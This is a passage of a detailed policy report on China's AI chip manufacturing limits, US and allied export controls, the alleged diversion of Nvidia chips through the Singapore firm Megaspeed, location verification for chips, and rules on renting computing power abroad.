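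Every additional exposure takes machine time and creates another chance of misalignment. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports an industry estimate that only about 40 per cent of chips made this way work, compared with the usual 80 per cent. If a layer needs four exposures instead of one, and only half as many chips work, the factory must make eight times as many exposures of that layer per working chip.

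Low yields also punish large dies. In the simplest model, defects fall randomly across the wafer, and a die works only if none land on it:

yield = e^(−defects per unit of area × die area)

If the 40 per cent figure applies to a die of 400 square millimetres, only 22 per cent of 665-square-millimetre dies would work at the same defect rate. Each of the two logic dies in the Ascend 950, Huawei's main AI chip of 2026, is the smaller size. The previous year's Ascend 910C used dies of the larger size, many of which reportedly came from TSMC. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably shrank the dies because it now relies much more on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer.

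SMIC's best process in mass production is a version of "7 nm". Such names label generations of technology and no longer match the size of any feature, so transistor density is a better comparison. SMIC fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. SMIC's next process should be about 20 per cent denser than its current one. David Dai of the broker Bernstein told Hindustan Times that Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have.

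By one estimate in the same article, Chinese factories own at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC's advanced capacity would rise from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027.

SMIC's capacity for 2026 is far more than Huawei needs for AI chips. A wafer has room for about 140 dies of 400 square millimetres. At a yield of 40 per cent, 56 would work, enough for 28 Ascend 950s. Making 1.5 million of them in a year would take about 4,500 wafers a month, less than a tenth of SMIC's capacity. SMIC has other customers, and its real yields are secret, but even at half that yield the chips would take less than a fifth of its capacity.

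China has also begun to make its own immersion DUV machines. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) describes this as a step towards limited commercial use. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts Chinese production at five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. At that rate, it would take 68 years to replace the 340 machines already in China, although production will presumably grow. Chinese toolmakers are much stronger in the machines that etch wafers and deposit material on them.

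### Memory and packaging

Memory limits China's AI chip production more than logic does. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is difficult to make because each stack contains eight, twelve or more thin memory dies, with fine vertical wires running through them, and one bad layer can ruin the stack. If 95 per cent of layers were good, only 54 per cent of twelve-layer stacks would work.

SK Hynix and Samsung began selling HBM3E, the type of high-bandwidth memory in Nvidia's H200, in 2024. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, produced its first small batches in 2026 and sent them to two Chinese chip designers for testing, according to The Tribune's *China's CXMT starts small-scale HBM3E production to supply domestic AI chipmakers*. People familiar with CXMT said it was three to five years behind the leaders, which have moved on to HBM4, the next generation.

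Hess (2026) reports in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* that CXMT was preparing in October to start regular production even though only 20 to 30 per cent of its output was usable. A company would normally wait for better yields, so the decision suggests that Chinese customers are desperate for memory. CXMT has money to improve its yields, having raised 57.9 billion yuan ($8.6 billion) when it listed its shares in July.

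Until now China has covered most of its shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) with foreign supplies. The United States restricted HBM exports in December 2024, but by then Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks. Epoch AI calculates that the stockpile was enough for one to two million Ascend chips and expects it to run out in 2026.

Epoch's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Half will be a version of the Ascend 950 that probably uses slower memory, which CXMT can make in quantity. Huawei designed this version for reading a user's prompt, which depends less on memory speed than writing the answer does. Another 430,000 will be older 910Cs that use up stockpiled memory and memory smuggled in 2025. Only 240,000 chips will have high-bandwidth memory (HBM) made in China, and a further 80,000 will have newly smuggled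 HBM.

Inc. Russia reports that Huawei raised the price of the Ascend 950DT, the version with HBM, by 60 per cent and blamed a lack of components. It also reports that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips at one site in Inner Mongolia. That is half of the 950DTs that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026.

Packaging could become a bigger obstacle later. Huawei wants its 2028 chip, the Ascend 970, to be four times as powerful as the 950. Most of that gain has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package, because SMIC's next process will provide only a small part of it. A large package wastes more good silicon when one connection fails. TSMC also plans to enlarge its packages, from 5.5 times the maximum size of a single die in 2026 to 14 times in 2028.

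### Chinese and American output

Chip counts exaggerate China's output because each Ascend does less work than a current Nvidia chip. Epoch AI therefore converts both companies' production into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same computing power on paper:

| Year and source of Huawei's memory | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources | 880,000 | 23 million |
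| 2028, Chinese HBM only | about 1 million | nearly 100 million |
| 2028, with ten times as much smuggled HBM as Chinese HBM | about 11 million | nearly 100 million |
| 2030, very optimistic growth in Chinese HBM | 12 to 18 million | no estimate |

Huawei's share for 2026 is less than 4 per cent, and the top of Epoch's range is 6 per cent. Epoch considers the smuggling scenario implausible for 2028 because it would require more than $40 billion of memory.

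These figures compare only Huawei and Nvidia, so they leave out Chinese designers such as Cambricon and Alibaba, as well as Google, Amazon and AMD. They also leave out software. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia. The gap is somewhat smaller in memory speed, which often matters most when a model answers users. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output in 2028 would be 3.2 per cent of Nvidia's by that measure, instead of about 1 per cent.

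HBM is the tightest limit in 2026. Epoch estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese memory makers can supply to Huawei, and that it gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. By 2028, the memory gap should fall to 11 times as CXMT expands, but the gap in computing power per gigabyte should grow to 9 times because SMIC cannot match TSMC's newest processes. The lack of EUV machines would then matter about as much as the lack of memory.

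A 4 per cent share, or 880,000 H100-equivalents, would on paper still fill 44 clusters of 20,000 chips, the size that Moonshot reportedly leases from Alibaba. Restrictions on chip factories therefore can't stop China from training an advanced model, but they do limit how many large models its companies can train at once, and how many people and AI agents those models can serve.

### Equipment controls in late 2026

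The American rules of October 2022 require licences for equipment going to Chinese factories that make advanced chips, and they stop American companies and citizens from helping those factories, including with maintenance. Washington also prevents TSMC and other foreign manufacturers from making advanced AI chips for Chinese designers. The HBM rule of December 2024 covers memory sold on its own. As the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* points out, HBM3E is therefore banned as a separate product, even though it is also part of the H200, which Washington later allowed Nvidia to sell to China.

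The Dutch government has kept ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019, and in 2023 it extended the restrictions to the best DUV machines. ASML can still sell some DUV models to China and service machines already there. Chinese factories bought the models that were still allowed, and China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 per cent in 2022 to 40 per cent in 2024. Japan, home of the toolmakers Tokyo Electron and Nikon, has required licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment since July 2023.

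The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would close most of these openings. Allies would have 150 days to adopt comparable restrictions, with a possible extension of up to 90 days, according to Zhang's *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (2026). If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to restrict certain foreign equipment itself. *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026) says it could do so by claiming authority over foreign machines that contain American technology. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to include the bill in the annual defence package, but Congress had not yet passed it.

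The bill's rules on servicing may matter more than its rules on sales. Repairs, software updates and other technical help at designated Chinese factories would need a licence, which officials would normally refuse. The supply of spare parts would stop too. Banning sales of new DUV machines would only slow China's expansion, because it already has hundreds of them. Without servicing, its existing production capacity could gradually shrink.

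Opponents expect the bill to backfire. A lithography specialist who writes as Lithos Graphein told Hindustan Times that the machines would probably end up with Shanghai Aishengna, which could hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart. ASML's chief financial officer also argues that the bill would speed up Chinese development. He has a financial interest, since ASML expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 sales to come from China, but that revenue also pays for the research that keeps ASML ahead. John Moolenaar, a Republican sponsor of the bill, replies that China will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and push the company out anyway.

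The bill allows up to eight months of negotiation, which would give Chinese companies time to stockpile again. They stockpiled HBM before the 2024 restriction and bought DUV machines heavily while they still could.

The chip industry also depends on China, which refines around 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, metals used in the powerful magnets in chipmaking machines. In October 2025 China announced licensing rules that would have covered foreign goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, with special scrutiny of advanced chipmaking. The following month it suspended the rules for a year as part of a trade truce with Washington. According to IO+, observers expect Beijing to respond to the MATCH Act with further limits on raw materials. China also adopted decrees in 2026 under which foreign companies could face heavy penalties for breaking contracts to comply with foreign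 sanctions, so ASML might be unable to obey both China and the United States.

### Have the controls slowed China or helped it?

Daniel Castro is president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think-tank with corporate donors. He argues in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (2026) that the controls created a rival. Five years earlier, he says, Chinese AI companies overwhelmingly relied on American technology and wrote their software for Nvidia's chips. Once they could no longer count on those chips, they invested in Chinese ones, and Huawei gained customers and money without having to compete with Nvidia. Castro accepts that the controls delayed projects and forced companies to use worse technology, but he thinks a delay is not a success if it ends with a stronger competitor.

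Market figures fit this account. Bernstein estimated that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market could fall from 66 per cent in 2024 to about 8 per cent in the coming years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Bernstein also estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from less than a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. Huawei says its next AI chip, the Ascend 960, will be ready in early 2027, nine months ahead of schedule, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026).

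The Council on Foreign Relations concludes the opposite, that Huawei can't catch Nvidia and the controls should stay. The hardware gap supports the claim about Huawei. Its Ascend 950DT has about half the arithmetic performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030.

Market share doesn't show which view is right, because Huawei's share will rise if Washington keeps Nvidia out of China, whether or not Huawei's chips improve. The number and quality of the chips that China can make are better evidence. A ban on selling finished AI chips to China gives Huawei customers, while a ban on selling tools and memory limits how many chips Huawei can make for them. Castro's argument is strong against the ban on finished chips, which smuggling also weakens, but less convincing against restrictions on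 tools and memory.

Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* reports that Huawei has no plans to export AI chips on a large scale because it can't meet demand at home, according to its rotating chairman, Eric Xu. More protected demand therefore brings Huawei money but few additional chips until CXMT can make more memory.

China's leading AI companies also still prefer Nvidia for training. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that this will last for at least a few years, partly because software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Castro cites the steady improvement of Chinese models as evidence that the controls are failing. But if those models were trained mostly on Nvidia chips, as K3 reportedly was, their quality is better evidence of gaps in the sales controls than of what China's own factories can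 do.

It is harder to know what China would have done without the controls. Beijing set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and made self-sufficiency a target in 2015, years before the American rules, so some of the progress since then would probably have happened anyway. But Chinese factories had little commercial reason to choose local tools until the controls restricted their access to better foreign ones.

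The next two years should provide better evidence. With the stockpile gone, Huawei will depend on Chinese HBM, slower memory and whatever it can smuggle. If CXMT's yields rise quickly and Huawei makes several million H100-equivalents from Chinese parts in 2028, Epoch's forecast will have been far too low and Castro's warning will look much stronger. Huawei is also trying to get around its lack of EUV machines by stacking layers of logic. The state-run Global Times' *Huawei's Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* (2026) reports that Huawei's first phone chip with this design has 53.5 per cent more transistors in the same area. Epoch doesn't expect an Ascend chip to use the method until 2030, two years after Nvidia plans to stack much denser logic.

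China could eventually make enough chips for today's largest training runs even if it stays far behind Nvidia. In Epoch's optimistic scenario, Huawei's output in 2030 would be between half and four-fifths of Nvidia's in 2026.

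## Megaspeed: controlling where AI chips are sold and shipped

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips, installs them in data centres across Southeast Asia and rents them to customers including Alibaba. American officials have been investigating since 2024 whether some of its chips went on to China, which US export law forbids without a licence. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In November 2026, after about a year of argument inside the Trump administration, the US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, which names foreign buyers who need a licence for American technology.

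### Four years of changing rules

In October 2022 the US government stopped Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China without a licence. The rule covered chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia made two versions for China, the A800 and H800, that exchanged data more slowly. A year later the government dropped the data-exchange test and relied mainly on total processing performance (TPP), roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second times the number of bits in each operation. The new rule covered the A800 and H800. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of about 2,400, compared with 15,800 for the H100.

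President Trump's second administration changed course several times. In May 2025 it dropped a Biden-era rule that would have limited chip sales to most countries. According to Business Today, the administration banned sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in April 2025, then allowed them again in July in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, which is as fast as the H100 at arithmetic, to approved Chinese customers, and that the government would take 25 per cent. The newer Blackwell and Rubin chips stayed off limits.

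The Commerce Department turned the announcement into a rule in January 2026. Officials' default had been to refuse licences for such chips, but they now judge each application separately if the chip is no better than the H200 or its AMD equivalent, the MI325X. According to Mondaq (2026), an independent US laboratory must test the product, and the seller must name any remote users in China, Russia and six other places. Under the rule's text in the Federal Register, exports also must not delay American orders, and shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers receive. If Americans bought a million H200s, China could get 500,000, which in H100-equivalents is more than half of Huawei's expected output for 2026.

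The government collects its 25 per cent through a tariff. The testing requirement brings the Taiwanese-made chips through American customs on their way to China.

Beijing has also restrained purchases. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, and officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. In January 2026 Mondaq still described China's willingness to import the permitted chips as uncertain. Washington has since approved several H200 buyers. Observer reports that customers headquartered in China spent $7.9 billion with Nvidia in the three months to late July 2026, about 8 per cent of Nvidia's revenue. That figure counts customers by the location of their headquarters, so it does not show how many chips entered China.

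### What Megaspeed bought

Megaspeed started in 2015 as 7Road International, an offshoot of a Chinese gaming company, and took its present name in March 2023. According to The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia Scandal*, its assets grew from $32.9 million to $2.98 billion in 2024, while its liabilities rose to nearly $3 billion. It therefore financed its growth almost entirely with money it owed to others.

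Some of that money came from Alibaba through a Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, which lent to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. Speedmatrix pledged its whole business as collateral. Megaspeed told Nvidia that Alibaba was an anchor customer, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in ETV Bharat's *Chinese National Charged In Singapore Played Key Role In Megaspeed* (2026). In November 2023, Megaspeed joined Nvidia's cloud partner programme, which gave it priority access to new chips.

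Reuters later reviewed internal records of 110 contracts and other approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion in total. That figure overstates the purchases, because it includes loans, refundable deposits and overlapping deals. The Standard's *Megaspeed's $13 billion in AI computing deals* lists the largest orders that Speedmatrix placed with Aivres Systems, a Californian supplier:

| Order | Value | Price per unit |
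|---|---|---|
| 2,362 servers with H100s | $578 million | $245,000 |
| 1,088 servers with H100s | $265 million | $244,000 |
| 2,248 servers with H200s | $547 million | $243,000 |
| 818 servers with H200s | about $199 million | $243,000 |
| 249 GB300 modules | $804 million | $3.2 million |

If each server holds the usual eight chips, the first four orders come to about 52,000 chips at roughly $30,000 each. The price of each GB300 module in the last order suggests that it is a full rack of 72 chips, so that order would add about 18,000. Reuters could not establish which orders went through. Other counts of Megaspeed's purchases are higher, including one by Le Monde, summarised in Head Topics' *Geheimniskrämer umgehen Chinas Chip-Embargo*, of about $4.6 billion in 2024 and 2025, with at least 136,000 AI processors.

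One detail in the records supports Megaspeed's account of itself as a rental business. Apex had a $445 million agreement for 2,248 "computing modules", exactly the number of servers in the larger H200 order. Speedmatrix probably bought those servers so that Alibaba could rent them, which was legal as long as the servers stayed outside China.

Aivres has ownership links to Inspur, a Chinese server maker that Washington blacklisted in 2023. Washington added six Inspur subsidiaries to the blacklist in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes*. Megaspeed ordered the GB300s from Aivres that July, a month after Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list. If Aivres delivered, Megaspeed got around Nvidia's ban by buying from another company.

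### The allegations of diversion

The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia technology and that American officials were investigating it. According to Tayyar's *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, which summarises the newspaper's findings, American officials who inspected Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia in September 2024 found some equipment still in its original boxes and worried that it would be shipped elsewhere once they left. They also suspected that some chips had already gone to China but had no conclusive evidence.

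The Information made a much larger allegation, reporting that a network of companies in China and Singapore had moved around 240,000 H100s, H200s and A100s, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. It linked Megaspeed and Speedmatrix to the network. Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* notes that Reuters could not verify this. If the number is right, the chips would be enough for twelve clusters the size of the one Moonshot reportedly leases from Alibaba.

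The value and number of chips are consistent, since they imply a price of about $31,000 a chip, close to the price in Megaspeed's records. But Megaspeed is very unlikely to have supplied them all. The total is over 100,000 more than the minimum that Le Monde counted in Megaspeed's purchases, and Megaspeed also needed chips for its own data centres.

The Wall Street Journal reported that Megaspeed brought servers to Malaysia, where Alibaba rented some legally, and that others went to Century Litong, a Shanghai technology company, in breach of US export controls. Corporate records connect the companies through people and shareholdings, but they do not show what happened to the servers. Le Monde could not reconstruct the route of the alleged shipments to China. Head Topics' *Megaspeed records show $13.3 billion in Nvidia AI chip contracts* notes that the internal records Reuters reviewed do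 not show hardware reaching China either.

### What investigators found

Singapore's police began investigating Megaspeed and several other companies in February 2025. The companies had bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether the servers then went elsewhere, contrary to the buyers' declarations. The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* reports that in February 2026 the police concluded they had too little evidence of an offence by Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive. They gave her a stern warning for playing down her role in the company, and Singapore barred her from returning. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues.

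Some American officials also suspect that Huang passed information to Beijing, which China denies. Singapore did not investigate her for espionage. Diverting chips would break US export law whether or not anyone involved was a spy.

Malaysia has found nothing against the company either. Its trade ministry is examining whether Speedmatrix re-exported any of its servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*, and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said there was no evidence they had left Malaysia. In Indonesia, police raided a Megaspeed subsidiary and found empty server racks, according to a headline in Head Topics' *US says Megaspeed probe began in 2024 over export control breaches*. The racks could be empty because someone moved the servers or because they never arrived.

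The American investigation is now criminal. In a joint statement in November 2026, the Commerce and Justice Departments said Commerce opened the investigation in 2024, requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean police the following month. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) notes that the statement announces no charges against Megaspeed.

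Megaspeed says that it follows US export law and that Huang left in August 2025. In December 2025, it claimed that reviews by the Commerce Department, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no illicit transfers. None of the three has publicly confirmed this, according to IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer as Trump Officials Clash*. Megaspeed has since hired an American law firm to count its chips and check its compliance, but it has not disclosed how many chips it owns.

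Nvidia says it investigated earlier claims of diversion and found no evidence. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation to Alice Huang), said in October 2026 that the company had counted every chip installed at Megaspeed. Such a count could clear Megaspeed if it matched the purchase records and someone outside the two companies checked it. Without that comparison, it shows only which chips were present that day, and chips still in boxes are easy to move afterwards.

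### Why the blacklisting took so long

Commerce can put a company on the Entity List because of a risk to national security, without first proving a crime. Axios reported that White House and intelligence officials had urged the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, to act against Megaspeed since autumn 2025, and that he resisted because a listing could worsen trade tensions with China. Commerce said one part of the account was false, a confrontation between Lutnick and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. But Townhall's *Megaspeed Finally Put on Commerce Blacklist* (2026) reports Bessent's public complaint that several departments had agreed on the listing for months, "but Commerce has the pen".

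The delay fits a wider pattern. In June 2026 Reuters reported that the administration was delaying the listing of more than 100 companies, including DeepSeek and the memory maker CXMT, after an interagency committee had approved adding them. Reuters' sources said that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge, had sought to avoid listing Chinese parties since late 2025 (Malay Mail, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *US Formally Delays Affiliates Rule for One Year in US-China Pact* (2025) reports that Washington had also suspended a rule extending the blacklist to companies majority-owned by listed firms, as part of a trade truce. Commerce added no one to the list between October 2025 and the Megaspeed decision.

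On 23 November 2026, the US Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed and six linked companies, including Speedmatrix and Apex. Alibaba says that Apex never diverted restricted chips and that it will challenge the decision, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the department's handling of the case.

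The listing may restrict less than it appears to. Chris McGuire, a Council on Foreign Relations fellow who worked on export controls in the Biden White House, noticed that Commerce had left out the Footnote 4 designation, which would have extended the restriction to foreign goods made with American technology. Since TSMC makes most Nvidia chips in Taiwan, McGuire thinks the listing has almost no effect on Megaspeed's access to them.

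Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* disagrees, because a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. Megaspeed needs a licence for those chips anyway, and its listing means officials will presume they should refuse one. On this reading, the gap covers only weaker chips and equipment such as foreign networking hardware. Malaysia's response could hurt Megaspeed more, because the country's trade ministry said it would advise data-centre operators not to provide space or services to the listed companies. Without those, Megaspeed cannot run the chips it already has.

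### Why resale is hard to police

A server with eight H100s costs about as much as a house, and a few people can load it onto a truck. In October 2026, Malaysian customs seized 30 servers worth about $12 million at Kuala Lumpur's airport that had allegedly been declared as electronic components. *DOJ Announces Shutdown Of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (Park, 2025) describes an American case in which smugglers relabelled Nvidia chips with an invented brand and classified them as generic computer parts. Prosecutors also accused one defendant of helping to stage fake inspections.

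Buyers can also hide behind new companies. A supplier usually sees only the first buyer, who can promise to use the servers in Singapore and then sell them on. Singapore has charged five people and six companies in a case that includes 917 servers. Blacklisting one firm leaves others free to buy. Republic World's *US Holds Off Blacklisting DeepSeek, CXMT And Over 100 Chinese Firms* quotes Philip Luck, who studies supply chains at a Washington think-tank, comparing the Entity List to whack-a-mole. Le Monde found that Novagate, which shares a managing director and contact address with Megaspeed, bought another $300 million of Nvidia equipment in the first five months of 2026.

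Invoices are of limited use for tracking chips, because the billing address is often not the destination. According to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore police bust major ring smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China-based DeepSeek*, Nvidia said customers used Singapore to centralise billing, while less than 2 per cent of its revenue in the 2025 financial year came from products shipped there.

There are few inspectors for the amount of trade they oversee. Congress set aside at least $10 million in the 2026 budget to enforce the restrictions on AI chips and related technologies, about the price of 41 of Speedmatrix's servers. American inspectors also need the host government's consent to enter a data centre abroad.

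Each country has information about only part of the route. Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so its prosecutors must show that someone lied to a supplier or broke another local law, which requires records from abroad. Singapore says it has repeatedly asked the United States for help with Supermicro, the American company that supplied servers, and has received little. The two governments also seem to disagree about when they began to cooperate. The New York Times reported that American officials took their concerns about Megaspeed to Singapore after the September 2024 inspection, but Singapore says it first learned of their interest in June 2025.

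Enforcement stops some shipments. CBS News' *Justice Department charges 4 men in U.S. in scheme to export AI* describes a group that allegedly sent 400 A100 chips to China in two shipments before officers disrupted two more. American prosecutors have charged 17 people in six such investigations under the Trump administration.

### How many chips reach China illegally

Researchers can't count smuggled chips directly, so they work from court cases, press investigations and signs of resale. In June 2025, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think-tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand had reached China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. For 2025, Epoch AI estimated 290,000 to 1.6 million, according to Scripps News' *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*.

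| Supply | Year | Number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled, CNAS estimate | 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Smuggled, Epoch AI estimate | 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Made by Huawei, Epoch AI estimate | 2025 | 800,000 |
| Made by Huawei, Epoch AI forecast | 2026 | 1.5 million |

The smuggled supply in 2025 was therefore between a third of Huawei's output and twice that output. The ratio was probably higher in computing power, since Huawei's chips are weaker. The ranges are too wide to show whether smuggling grew between the two years, especially as the two organisations may have used different methods.

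Legal sales are hard to compare by number of chips, but revenue allows a rough comparison. In one quarter of 2026, Nvidia received $7.9 billion from Chinese customers, slightly more than the value of all the chips in the network alleged by The Information. That would buy about 260,000 H200s at $30,000 each, although the revenue also includes other products and may include chips for use outside China.

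Culper Research, an American short seller, claims that Chinese users still account for about 20 per cent of Nvidia's chip sales through illegal diversion and Southeast Asian intermediaries. Its figure warrants more caution than the other two because short sellers profit when a company's shares fall.

### How a chip could prove where it is

Inspectors would have an easier job if chips could report their own location. Satellite positioning is a poor fit, since the signals rarely reach the inside of a data centre and are easy to fake. A better method uses the time that a message takes to travel:

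1. The manufacturer stores a secret key in the chip. A matching public key lets others check the chip's signature.
2. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it.
4. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

The signature identifies the chip, and the random number stops anyone from preparing an answer in advance. Since no signal can outrun light, the delay sets a limit on the distance:

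maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. The true distance is usually shorter, because cables take detours and the chip needs time to sign. A radio link could carry the signal at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a cautious inspector would assume the chip could be up to 1,500 kilometres away.

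That is precise enough for many cases. Mainland China is more than 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip that responds to a Singapore server within 10 milliseconds cannot be there. Using servers in several places can narrow the area further, since the chip must be within the maximum distance from each one.

A slow reply of 40 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 4,000 kilometres of the server. That range includes Shanghai, but a chip in Kuala Lumpur could take just as long to reply on a congested network. The system therefore needs trusted servers near the approved data centres. It works less well close to a border, where permitted and forbidden places fall within the same radius.

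The method also depends on keeping the secret key inside the chip. Someone who extracted it could leave a small device in Malaysia to answer for a chip in China. Forwarding the messages to China would not work, because that adds delay. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip, and then the server records only that it has stopped answering. An inspector could follow up. The manufacturer could also design chips to stop working without regular checks, but a fault or cyberattack might then disable an honest customer's data centre. Chips already in use would need new software, and some may lack a sufficiently secure key.

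The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require companies to verify that AI chips remain in authorised locations. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* reported in April 2026 that the bill was still moving through the legislative process. The requirement could make Chinese customers less willing to buy the chips that Washington permits. When China's regulator questioned Nvidia about the H20 chip in 2025, it cited American calls for tracking functions in exported chips.

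### Do controls on hardware still fit the technology?

Chatham House, a London foreign-policy institute, argues that export controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI. It cites smuggling, but its broader objection is that the policy treats AI capability as a matter of hardware, which is no longer accurate. Kimi K3 is close to the best American models, which gives this argument some support.

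Defenders of the controls blame much of the failure on weak enforcement. In *Jensen Returns*, Schneider discussed the Megaspeed listing with McGuire and Peter Harrell, another former Biden official. *Jensen Returns* argued for laws that would require Commerce to refuse licences instead of leaving the choice to officials, and pointed out that several bills before Congress, including the MATCH Act, do not deal with smuggling.

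Prices suggest that hardware still matters a great deal. In October 2026 Northwestern Polytechnical University, which has military ties and has been on the Entity List since 2001, bought H200s from a Chinese supplier. Reports differ on whether it bought two or four, but both put the price at about $62,000 each, twice what Speedmatrix's records imply. Some of the difference must come from buying so few, but a buyer with an easy substitute would have little reason to pay so much. Moonshot's suspension of new subscriptions also suggests that hardware still matters.

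Chatham House's argument depends largely on the word "alone", and McGuire and Harrell could accept it while still wanting stricter enforcement. The harder problem for both sides is that controlling shipments does not control who uses the chips. Even if all the servers Speedmatrix ordered had stayed in Malaysia and passed a location check, Alibaba could still have used them legally from China.

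## Rented computing: the US rule of November 2026

A Chinese company can rent servers in Malaysia and use them over the internet. The chips stay in Malaysia, so for years American officials did not treat the rental as an export to China. That changed on 19 November 2026, when the US Commerce Department began to require a licence for advanced chips in foreign data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

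US export law covers commodities, software and technology. In January 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, decided that selling computing capacity fell outside that law, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The bureau confirmed its view in 2014. It reasoned that a cloud provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

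This made little difference to AI until the chip controls of 2022 gave Chinese companies a strong reason to rent. In October 2023 the bureau extended the controls to chips sent to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, so Alibaba could no longer import Nvidia's best chips into a data centre of its own in Malaysia. But the rule did not cover a Malaysian company that bought the chips and rented them to Alibaba. Imports of AI chips into Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose sharply, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes, and operators built data centres there to serve customers in China.

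American cloud companies took part in this trade too. In ChinaTalk's January 2025 discussion *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle and Google. He also said Malaysia had been adding around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024.

### Earlier attempts to control renting

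In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The draft would mainly have given officials information about who was renting.

A year later the department tried to limit the number of chips in each country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted countries into three tiers. Crouse (2025), in *US Chip Export Rule Proposes Limits to Thwart Chinese GPUs*, lists the main terms:

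| Tier | Limit on advanced chips |
|---|---|
| 18 allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan | None |
| Most other countries, including Israel and Mexico | The equivalent of 50,000 per country, or double that with a security agreement |
| China, Russia and other restricted countries | Barred |

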